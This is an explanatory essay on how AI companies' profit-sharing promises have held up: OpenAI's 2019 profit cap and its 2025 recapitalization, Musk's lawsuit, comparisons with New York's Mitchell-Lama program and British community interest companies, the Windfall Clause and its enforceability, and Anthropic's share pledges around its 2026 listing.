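The promise to Ben & Jerry's charity broke down even though it was cheap to keep. A profit cap can cost investors far more. The cap affects them only if the company does extremely well, but then they give up all returns above it. OpenAI adopted the best-known profit cap in 2019 and removed it in 2025, while the company was still losing money.

### How the 2019 cap worked

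OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2017 its founders feared that donors would never give enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and any returns above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their investment and expected to set a lower one for later investors.

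An investor who put in $10 million, the figure TechCrunch used to explain the cap, could receive at most $1 billion. If her stake turned out to be worth $1.5 billion, she would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. Without the cap, she would keep the full $1.5 billion. If her stake were worth $900 million, or 90 times her investment, she would keep all of it with or without the cap.

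The nonprofit might have waited a long time for its share, because the cap limited what investors received, not what their stakes were worth on paper. OpenAI had to pay investors the full capped amount before the nonprofit shared in the rest. Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, put that amount "north of $250 billion".

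OpenAI took some care to make the promise look firm. The paperwork for investors and employees opened with large purple boxes stating that the mission came before their returns, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. But each investor negotiated a separate cap in private, and OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

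### How the limits grew

| Investment | Most the investor could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First investors, 2019 | Depended on the investment | 100 |
| Microsoft, July 2019: $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, March 2021: $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023: $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

OpenAI gave later investors lower multiples, as it had said it would, but the yearly increase in the 2023 deal's profit limit could undo much of that. If OpenAI paid out nothing in the meantime, Microsoft's $60 billion limit would grow to about $372 billion after ten increases, and from 2040 it would be more than 100 times the original investment. A stake that started below the limit and grew by 15 percent a year would never reach it, so the nonprofit would receive nothing from that stake.

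The nonprofit was supposed to hold this right for the public's benefit, but the public could hardly follow any of this. The Information and The Economist reported the 20 percent increase in 2023, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it when an online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collected what outsiders knew. The judge described Microsoft's limits in January 2026, three months after the cap ended.

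### Money that came with a condition

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was discussing a new structure with Microsoft by February 2022, nine months before the company released ChatGPT. One aim was to end the nonprofit's formal control. Investors began to press for this after November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors fired Altman and then took him back within days. According to Fortune (2025), the investors told him they never again wanted that board to be able to put their investment at risk.

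Investors then wrote the demand into their contracts. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI had not changed its nonprofit structure within two years. The following March, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025.

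In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would hold shares and run a program of charitable work but no longer control the company. Press reports put the value of the shares at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and three legal and policy advocates, calculates that this is between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

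The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object to the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had to represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened her review in October 2024, hired her own lawyers and an investment bank, and finished more than a year later.

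In May 2025, after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control but said it would remove the caps on profit. By September it was offering the nonprofit shares worth at least $100 billion, while still finishing what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) called "painful negotiations" with Microsoft.

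It is hard to say how much of that improvement the two attorneys general won. OpenAI's valuation was rising anyway, and in February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI, which must have made $30 billion look like a low price for the nonprofit's interest. Still, the deal reached under state scrutiny gave the nonprofit a larger percentage, as well as more dollars, than its own directors had first proposed, and let it keep powers that their plan would have removed.

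### What the nonprofit received and what it gave up

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A stake reported at about 2 percent, plus everything above the caps | 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
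| Control | Ran the business through its own board | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| When profit and mission conflict | Mission came first | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right |

The warrant gives the Foundation the right to buy more shares at a set price. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation gains only if the share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, and that it gains more the higher the price is above that level. Suppose a share cost $10 at the start and the set price is $100. If shares trade at $150 in October 2040, the Foundation makes $50 on each share it buys. If they trade at $95, it makes nothing, even if they had reached $200 five years earlier.

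A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year. That is possible for an AI company, but few companies of OpenAI's size have sustained it for so long. As of mid-2026, OpenAI had still not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers (PitchBook, 2026), so outsiders can't value it. Hedley and his co-authors also worry that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

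The Foundation has real control over the company. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. But at the time of the change, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people supervised and ran the company. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though outside shareholders can remove no more than a third of them in any twelve months.

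Hedley and his co-authors, who had campaigned against the December plan, judged the final version much better but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Whether the public lost a windfall

Critics think the recapitalization took away money that OpenAI had promised to humanity. Mowshowitz calls it theft. Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that the public has lost unless the stake and the warrant together are worth as much as the old right to profits above the cap.

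OpenAI argues that the old right was worth little unless the company had enough capital to succeed, and that investors would not provide enough under the cap. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, argued that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit owns ordinary shares, so it gains whenever the company's value rises and doesn't have to wait for investors to reach their caps.

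A simple calculation shows what each side has to believe. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the caps totaled by 2025, so the calculation assumes $1 trillion. It ignores the nonprofit's small earlier stake, the warrant, and any new shares that would dilute the 26 percent.

| Total that OpenAI is ever worth to all its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
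| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit's shares are worth more to it than its old right to profits above the caps if OpenAI turns out to be worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the old right would have been worth more. At $10 trillion, the nonprofit's warrant would make up some of the difference, but how much is unknown. If the caps had stayed at $250 billion, the threshold would have been $338 billion, which is less than the roughly $500 billion OpenAI was valued at when it made the change.

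Very large outcomes matter even if they are unlikely. Suppose OpenAI will be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing if the company is worth $1 trillion and $9 trillion if it is worth $10 trillion. On average, the nonprofit does better with the cap if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is above about 4 percent. OpenAI's leaders can't easily call that chance negligible, because they wrote in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff.

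Their best reply is that keeping the cap would have made the company smaller. How much smaller it would have to be for the nonprofit to gain from the exchange depends on how well the company does without the cap. If OpenAI reaches $10 trillion without the cap, the nonprofit has gained only if a capped OpenAI would have stayed below $3.6 trillion, or 36 percent of the uncapped value. If it reaches $2 trillion, the threshold is $1.52 trillion, or 76 percent.

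There is decent evidence that investors cared about the cap. At the October 2025 valuation, Microsoft's new stake of about 27 percent was worth about $135 billion, while the three limits on its profit added up to $104 billion that year. On paper, the stake was worth more than the old terms would then have let Microsoft keep, although the combined limit was rising and would have passed $135 billion in January 2027.

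But investors who wanted the cap removed were not necessarily unwilling to invest under it. OpenAI had already raised $13 billion from Microsoft with caps in place, and SoftBank was still offering at least half its round if the restructuring failed. OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion by spring 2026, but Anthropic's rose even faster over the same period, so the market explains at least part of the increase.

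Mowshowitz's doubt that a charity can hold on to a claim on profits is a reason to object less to the exchange. If the right to the excess had only a 1 in 4 chance of surviving until OpenAI was worth $10 trillion, its expected value at that valuation was $2.25 trillion, less than the $2.6 trillion that the 26 percent stake would be worth. Mowshowitz does not draw that conclusion, partly because he also doubts that OpenAI will honor the warrant.

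OpenAI's case is therefore strongest if the company is moderately successful, while the critics' case is strongest if it becomes enormously successful, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. In 2019 OpenAI promised the public nearly all profits above a certain level. It changed the promise before reaching that level, and will probably owe much less if it does become that successful. The pledge therefore counts as rewritten, even if the nonprofit ends up richer as a result.

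### The clause about artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had a different kind of trigger, the creation of AGI. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Once OpenAI had built AGI, Microsoft would have no right to it, and the nonprofit could decide whether anyone should sell it.

OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is open to dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test, the ability to earn about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft had good reason to dislike the clause, because a board that had fired its chief executive without warning might one day cut off the technology behind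 many of Microsoft's products.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their terms as part of the recapitalization. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. An independent expert panel would have to confirm any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until it did. In April 2026 the companies changed the contract again, so that OpenAI's payments run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress.

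The panel was a better judge than OpenAI's board, which would have been ruling on its own company's obligations. But by the time the parties made the trigger more reliable, much less depended on it. Microsoft gave up several rights in return, including its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The public received no separate compensation for losing the possibility that a nonprofit would keep AGI off the market, a loss that Hedley and his co-authors call "poignant".

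### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken the money for an open, nonprofit project and then turned it into a business. His case concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose more than the cap, which he dismissed as "illusory".

OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given up his interest by donating through donor-advised funds. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She held that California law allows donors to sue, which the University of Bridgeport's donor could not do under Connecticut law. She also reasoned that requiring donors to give directly in order to sue would make a great many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

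She also thought a jury should see Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman assured Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if they turned OpenAI into a business three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes are embarrassing but don't settle the case, since Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018.

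California's attorney general had declined to join the suit. His office said Musk had not shown that the suit would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Musk later asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court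 for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The appeal may be difficult to win, because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact, and when Musk should have known of the alleged betrayal is largely a question of fact.

The deadline for suing makes it hard to enforce a promise that changes a little at a time. Musk had three years to sue for fraud from when he discovered it or should have, so he could not rely on anything he should have spotted before August 2021. He argued that OpenAI had changed too gradually for him to see the full extent of it until 2023. But in 2019 the nonprofit still controlled the company, which had just promised it everything above the cap, so a court might well have told a donor who sued then that no promise had been broken yet.

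### A cap with an exit

New York State's Mitchell-Lama program, created in 1955, gave developers cheap public mortgages and property tax breaks to build apartments. In return, developers accepted public control of rents and a cap on their profits, originally 6 percent a year on the money they had invested. They built 269 projects with more than 105,000 apartments under the state's supervision, and others under New York City's.

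Owners could leave after a set period by paying off the mortgage. The period was 35 years at first, but the state soon cut it to 20 for projects financed from May 1959 onward, to attract more developers. The state, like OpenAI, weakened its promise to attract capital, but it differed from OpenAI in applying the change to future projects and publishing the new terms.

Twenty years later, many owners had a strong reason to leave the program. Suppose a landlord had invested $2 million and could take $120,000 a year. If the building would earn $3 million at market rents, leaving would multiply his income by 25. As property values recovered, owners took out tens of thousands of apartments, most of them rentals, including more than 1,300 at Independence Plaza in Lower Manhattan in 2004. Many tenants in older buildings then came under the city's ordinary rent regulation, but tenants in newer buildings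 often had no such protection.

The program's resident-owned cooperatives have left much less often. Their residents also have a large financial motive to leave, because they may then be able to sell their apartments for many times what they paid. But most of them have to agree. Southbridge Towers, a cooperative of roughly 1,650 households also in Lower Manhattan, needed a two-thirds vote to leave in 2014 and barely got it. New York has since raised the requirement to 80 percent.

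None of these owners broke their promise. They had agreed to limit their profits for a fixed period, and the city had cheap apartments for at least that long. The tenants who lost those apartments had little complaint against the landlords, but they did have one against the legislators who set the period.

### A cap with a regulator

A British community interest company has no such way to remove its cap on dividends. Parliament created this legal form in 2004 for businesses that serve a community, and tens of thousands now use it. These companies may pay private shareholders no more than 35 percent of the profits available for dividends.

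An "asset lock" stops them from taking the rest later. The company can't sell its property cheaply or give it away, except to a charity or another locked company, or for the community's benefit. If it closes, shareholders get back at most what they paid for their shares, and whatever is left goes to another locked body. The company can become a charity but not an ordinary business. Each company reports every year to a public regulator, which can remove directors if necessary.

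Even this cap has been loosened. The rules originally also limited the dividend on each share to 5 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. In 2010 the limit became 20 percent of what the shareholder had paid for it, and in 2014 it was removed because investors had found it unattractive and confusing. OpenAI made a similar argument for lifting its own cap. But this change applied to every company under the rules, followed a public consultation, and left the 35 percent limit and the asset lock in place.

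### Who has to agree

A Mitchell-Lama landlord could end his profit cap on his own after 20 years, while the owners of a community interest company can't end theirs even if they all agree. OpenAI's cap was in between, since the nonprofit's directors had to agree to give up the nonprofit's rights. But those directors were also responsible for a company that needed money from investors who wanted the cap gone. The attorneys general were the only people in the negotiations whose sole job was to look after the beneficiaries.

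OpenAI's cap was especially weak because the company kept needing new money. Each time it raised more, the new investors could ask for a higher limit or none at all. A Mitchell-Lama landlord, by contrast, had raised what he needed by the time his tenants moved in, so nobody could demand better terms halfway through. A company that will need far more capital later can't easily protect a promise to share its profits by writing it into its early investors' contracts.

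Keeping the terms private weakened the cap further. The rules on community interest companies are public, and a government has to change them publicly. OpenAI's nonprofit could lose much of its claim because the cap in one investor's contract rose by 20 percent a year, without anyone announcing that the promise had changed.

A locked cap like the British one would have been much harder to remove, but it might have prevented OpenAI from growing. Most community interest companies have no shareholders, and none has tried to raise billions of dollars. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion for the chance of receiving $20 billion. It probably would not have done so under British rules, which would have limited its dividends and let it recover only what it had paid for its shares when the company closed.

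## The Windfall Clause

OpenAI wrote its profit cap into contracts with investors, who then wanted it removed. Under the Windfall Clause, companies would make a similar promise in a contract with an outside body set up to receive the money, and they would sign before anyone knew which of them would grow rich. EA Forum's *windfall clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe and colleagues developed it in a 2020 report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, with some funding from OpenAI. They were not confident that companies ought to adopt it, but thought it deserved serious study.

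### How much a company would owe

Any organization that might earn enormous profits from AI could sign the clause, though the 2020 report deals mainly with private companies. Each year the company would compare its profit before tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. This would work better than a fixed dollar threshold, because a profit that is extraordinary today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

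The payments rise in brackets, like an income tax. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these thresholds:

| Profit as a share of gross world product | The same range today | Rate owed on profit in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

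A company that earned $5 trillion, the profit in the report's example, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20 percent of the remaining $3.8 trillion ($760 billion). The total is $771 billion, or 15 percent of its profit. The report put the bill at $488 billion because its example was set in 2060, when the world economy should be much larger.

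O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates only as an illustration. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm that would have owed anything in 2018, and they found no company that had ever reached the 20 percent bracket. They set the 1 percent rate at about what a large American company already gives to charity. Small early payments would give everyone practice and make it harder for a company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

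The schedule applies to each company separately, so the total owed depends on how profits are divided. Five companies that each earned $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion apiece, or $44 billion in all. One company that earned $5 trillion would owe $771 billion. The clause is therefore insurance against a single dominant company, and would raise little if several companies shared the profits.

### Who would receive the money

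The report sketches three possible recipients. One, a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good per dollar. Its managers would live in different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. Its charter could give an outside watchdog the right to sue the managers, which usually only an attorney general can do. Another, an AI for Good Fund, would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

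The simplest recipient is a Windfall Trust, with every living person as an equal beneficiary. If it paid out the $771 billion as cash, each person would get about $93 that year. That would help a very poor family but hardly affect an American who had lost her job to AI. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a project to create such a body, which would pay the poorest people first and gradually raise a minimum income. The project's founders still had to settle how the trust would work legally and who would govern it.

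### How long signing stays cheap

The case for signing depends on the low expected cost, $649 million in the report's example, and on the goodwill that signing would earn. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a precedent from 1946. Union Minière, a Belgian company, had made huge profits from uranium in the Congo and feared criticism and nationalization, so it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

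The low cost at signing is also why *The Windfall Clause* argues that directors may lawfully agree to the clause. It compares the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and by 2013 they had brought him $5.3 billion before tax. Nobody thinks the size of that gain made the directors' decision unlawful. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since options reward someone for making the company more valuable and a gift to the world's poor does not.

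O'Keefe and colleagues think a stockholder would fail if she waited until a payment was due and then asked a court to stop it. A recipient with a valid contract is an innocent party, and courts are reluctant to cancel an innocent party's rights. Payments under an old contract are also not new wrongs, so they would not restart the three-year limit on suing. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company might, oddly, be able to sign the clause lawfully but not pay lawfully. They think a court would reject that result, though no court has considered a contract like this one.

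All of these arguments weaken as the windfall approaches. The table uses the report's method, with $488 billion owed every year forever and a 10 percent discount rate, and changes only the windfall's probability and date.

| Years until the first payment | Chance of a windfall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1% | $0.65 billion |
| 20 | 10% | $59 billion |
| 5 | 50% | $1.4 trillion |
| 0 | Certain | $4.9 trillion |

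The leading AI companies are probably no longer in the top row. Suppose that a tenth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation reflects the hope of earning $5 trillion a year. The clause would take 15 percent of those profits, so signing it now would cost stockholders about $23 billion, before any effect on taxes. That is 35 times the 2020 estimate, and a board would find it much harder to call modest.

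O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that, for this reason, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon. If so, the clause will attract the companies least likely to owe anything.

### Ways to avoid paying

O'Keefe hopes that careful drafting can prevent evasion, which is most plausible for the simplest tricks. A company might book its profits in a subsidiary or a sister company, so the 2020 report proposes applying the clause to the whole corporate group and counting profits wherever they arise. A company might also pay the money to stockholders as dividends first, but American companies may not pay dividends out of money they need for their debts, and a binding clause would create a debt.

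Selling the technology to a company that never signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that stockholders would gain nothing from a sale. In their example, the company owes two thirds of the technology's earnings under the clause. The sale price would count as profit, so the company would owe two thirds of that too, and stockholders would do better only if the buyer paid more than the technology is worth.

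The argument holds if the company sells at full price. But suppose a controlling stockholder realizes before anyone else that one division is about to make a fortune. The company could transfer that division to a firm not bound by the clause, in exchange for shares that reflect the division's low apparent value, and distribute those shares to its own stockholders. The stockholders would then benefit from the windfall through the other firm, and the company that signed the clause would never earn it.

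A company could also stay below the threshold without hiding anything. Money spent on research reduces profit, so a company that put all its revenue into building better models would owe nothing, even if its rising share price made its stockholders rich. A trigger based on market value would apply to such a company, though the company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any wording of the clause could hold up against a company's lawyers. In a critique that O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022), he argues that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause today might have $10 million, a millionth as much. The most lopsided case he found was McDonald's libel suit against two activists,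 in which the activists spent about £30,000 over ten years and the company spent several million dollars, a ratio of less than 1,000 to 1.

Leike's figures assume a clause that takes nearly all of a company's earnings. Under the 2020 schedule, a company earning $11 trillion today would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that fighting the clause in court, though $2 trillion is still far more than anyone has ever spent on a lawsuit. One reader made a better reply, that extra lawyers soon stop helping. Once a company has hired the best ones and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars won't change what the contract says. Leike credits a colleague with pointing out that the recipients would also have trillions at stake and could spend heavily if they could raise the money.

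O'Keefe's own answer was to name one recipient or a few, since billions of individual beneficiaries would struggle to organize a lawsuit, and to make the company pay their legal fees. He thinks the best option would be to turn the right to payment into a financial security. Investors who bought the security would enforce it to get the money, as the Auris shareholders did when they sued Johnson & Johnson. But if the recipient sold the security while a windfall still looked unlikely, the price would be low, and the investors would collect any windfall payment meant for the public.

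### What an English court could award

Several AI companies operate in Britain, and English law may protect the recipient less well than American law. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's project shelved in 2023, examines the obstacles. It identifies the lack of an adequate remedy if the company broke the contract as the most serious, and does not count directors' duties among them.

The difficulty arises mainly when a company breaks the contract before earning the windfall, for example by selling the crucial technology. English judges can award damages for a lost chance, but they ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". A recipient would have to convince a judge that the company had been on its way to earning more than 1 percent of the world's output, and the company would probably deny it. If the company has already earned the profits, the recipient can point to its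 accounts and claim the amount set in the schedule.

A court can instead order a company to keep its promise, but seldom does if money would be adequate compensation. It won't do so if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer. A company might therefore calculate that breaking its promise is cheaper than keeping it.

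Careful drafting would help. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends that the contract state its purpose at the start, require good faith in general and in particular situations, and ban specific maneuvers. The contract could require the company to give the recipient a day's notice before transferring its technology in exchange for shares, just enough time to ask for an injunction. The recipient should also give something in return, or the parties should sign the contract as a deed, or both.

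Drafters could also let a panel of experts, rather than a judge, decide how likely the windfall was, though the company would presumably insist on appointing some skeptics. Promising a special class of shares instead of cash may work better, because English judges are more willing to order a party to deliver something the recipient can't buy elsewhere. None of this would stop a quick sale to a buyer who didn't know about the clause. Good-faith terms may not help much either, since English courts have often read them narrowly.

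### How the clause could slow a race

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause to spread the wealth from AI, but it might also make AI safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to an existing mathematical model in which companies race to build an extremely powerful AI system. Each company has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

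A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe winner is worth something in between, depending on how much a company dislikes losing. Suppose it is worth 0.5, and everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the probability of avoiding disaster, the runner-up can expect 0.5s from losing, or it can cut its own safety to just below s − 0.2 and win, which is worth about s − 0.2. The leader stays ahead only if s − 0.2 is no greater than 0.5s, so the highest safety level it can choose is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

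Now suppose the companies have pledged half of the prize to causes they value at 0.8, nearly as much as winning. A safe win is then worth 0.9 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8), and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.65 (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). The runner-up has less to gain from overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.72 without losing its lead, and the chance of disaster falls to 28 percent. Both companies are better off, despite the leader's donation, because a prize is worth nothing if the race ends in disaster. A pledge of about 65 percent would remove the danger.

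The clause helps most when the race is most dangerous, which is when there are many competitors, they are closely matched, or they hate to lose. Companies also have to like where the money goes. In the paper's main example, two companies don't yet know who is ahead, and both gain from pledging the whole prize if they think the donation is at least about 60 percent as good as winning.

These pledges are much larger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues suggested. A 15 percent pledge, the share of a $5 trillion profit due under their schedule, raises the leader's safety in the example above only from 0.40 to 0.46.

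The model also makes strong assumptions. Companies choose their safety level once, a disaster harms all of them equally, and no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. It also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. That condition is hard to reconcile with the advice in the English analysis that signatories should not urge their rivals to join. A regulator might treat campaigning for industry-wide adoption as an agreement to restrict competition, which would void the contracts and expose the companies to fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide sales. According to the analysis, this is unlikely but worth guarding against.

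The most important assumption is that the winner pays. The paper calls an early clause credible because companies seldom want to leave once they learn who is ahead, but it shows this only for companies that are still racing and in danger. After a safe win the danger is over, and the winner in the paper's example gets 1 by keeping the whole prize and 0.9 by honoring the clause. If its rivals expect it to default, they will race as if nobody had signed. The model therefore shows why companies would want a clause that courts can enforce, but not that such a clause is possible.

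### Whose money it becomes

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that the clause could make the AI race worse. A chief executive can normally use only a few percent of the company's profits for her own purposes. If the clause lets her direct up to half of them to causes she considers good for humanity, she gains enormous political influence at the expense of ordinary investors, including millions of people with pensions. Her rivals would then be even more desperate to stop her from winning.

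The race model shows why the choice of recipient matters. It assumes that every company values the donations equally. If the winner instead values giving the money away as much as keeping it, and the losers dislike its causes as much as they dislike its profits, the clause has no effect on the race, however large the pledge. Larks expects the clause to be harmful, because most chief executives would control far more money with it than without it.

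One reader objected that all three recipients in the 2020 report are independent of the company. Larks accepted this but replied that managers would still have great influence over how any such trust was set up. Larks thought board oversight would not help much, because many technology founders hold extra votes or fill the board with friends. Larks would rather name the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. One option is to pay everyone on Earth an equal amount of cash, which is roughly what the Windfall Trust would do.

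### From clauses to shares

No company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023, Larks knew of none that had backed such a promise with a binding trust, and no later signatory is known. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signers, asks people who benefit from AI to share their gains and support a universal basic income. As a public commitment, it resembles the Giving Pledge more than O'Keefe's contract.

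AI companies have instead begun to set aside shares. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2020, in which a company might create new shares for a charity once its profits or market value passed a threshold. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant works much like that. But the foundation's 26 percent stake and the 5 percent of shares that Anthropic has promised to its own public benefit fund don't depend on a windfall.

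A charity that already holds shares doesn't have to prove that a threshold was crossed, and it gains as soon as the company grows. It may also receive more money. Ignoring taxes and any new shares, a 5 percent stake earns more than the Windfall Clause would pay unless the company's yearly profit exceeds about $1.5 trillion. For a 26 percent stake, profit would have to exceed about $16 trillion. Whatever the public lost when OpenAI lifted its cap, in almost any plausible future the stake it got in return would earn more than O'Keefe and colleagues would have asked for.

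Pledging shares has its own weakness, because companies need to raise capital. Investors may avoid a company that has promised part of its profits to charity, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying the charity in shares and letting later investors buy a class that ranks ahead of the charity's. That would keep the company competitive, but each new funding round could shrink the charity's claim, much as OpenAI's later deals with Microsoft shrank its nonprofit's claim.

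Shares also do not determine who should benefit. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not decided how transparent their plans will be or who will choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment but found it hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract."

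## The promises of Anthropic and OpenAI that are now falling due

Anthropic and its selling stockholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026. The stock opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23, according to Canelakes. The value of three promises to give away Anthropic stock now depends on that price. The company has set aside shares in a fund, it matches shares that its employees give, and its seven founders have pledged most of their own. At $83 a share, the three promises are worth about $250 billion, or roughly 40 percent of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

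Lockups still stop most employees and founders from selling or giving away the bulk of their shares, and Anthropic has set no date for its fund to pay anything out. It is therefore too early to call any of the three promises honored or broken.

Anthropic has said that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the "public good", as Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in October. By the published share counts, the largest part is the founders' pledge, about 8 percent of the company, which the founders can withdraw. The fund makes up 5 percent, and the employees' gifts and the match together make up a little under 5 percent.

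### A fund inside the company

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, into its Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright, a form that lets it switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic mentions large donations to ordinary nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. It has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

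Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make some payments to individuals that a charity can't. But an LLC doesn't have to follow the payout rule for private foundations, and it can disclose much less. Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, which at least gives it a reason to transfer them.

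Until then, Anthropic has given nothing away, because it has only moved its own shares into a company it owns. Mittendorf called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic has announced nothing that would prevent it from taking the shares back or changing the fund's purpose. No charity has a claim on the shares, and a state attorney general would probably have little authority over an ordinary LLC. Anthropic could fix much of this in the fund's rules, which it says it will publish in the coming months.

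Stockholders would gain if the company canceled the fund, because each share would then represent a slightly larger part of the business. But they would have a poor case for demanding it, because Anthropic disclosed the fund before the listing. People who bought at $83 knew that 5 percent of the company was meant for others.

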